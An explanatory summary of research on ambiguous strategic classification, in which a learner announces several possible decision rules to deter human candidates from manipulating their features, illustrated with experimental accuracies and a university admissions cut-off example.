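In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the learner announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. Candidates assume the worst, so they manipulate only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. With several features, the region that satisfies every rule can have corners, so a learner using a linear rule can create a more complicated boundary between candidates who manipulate and those who don't.

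In an experiment on artificial data, a classifier that ignored manipulation was 62.9% accurate, while a fully disclosed classifier that anticipated it was 88.4% accurate. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The data favoured this approach because three straight lines determined who was qualified. In another experiment, with normally distributed data, the social burden first fell and then rose moderately as more rules were announced.

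The paper gives everyone the same cost function and doesn't model groups. It concludes that a range of possible cut-offs on a single scale has only a limited effect, because it works like a change in everyone's manipulation costs. With two groups, though, announcing a range can eliminate errors in both, which no published cut-off can do. Suppose the university in the running example announces that its cut-off will be somewhere between 0.4 and 0.733, and then uses 0.4. Unqualified members of A can't afford to reach 0.733, so they stay where they are and the university rejects them. Qualified members of B get in even if they can't afford to reach 0.733. The university makes no errors in either group, although many qualified applicants spend money they didn't need to.

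This works even if applicants don't assume the worst. If they thought every cut-off in the range equally likely, their chance of acceptance would rise by 3 per unit of score above 0.4, and no unqualified applicant would gain by manipulating. The announcement would deter them as a lottery does, without the errors of an actual lottery. But this works only while applicants believe the higher cut-offs are possible. Once they learned from earlier results that the university always used 0.4, unqualified applicants would raise their scores to reach it.
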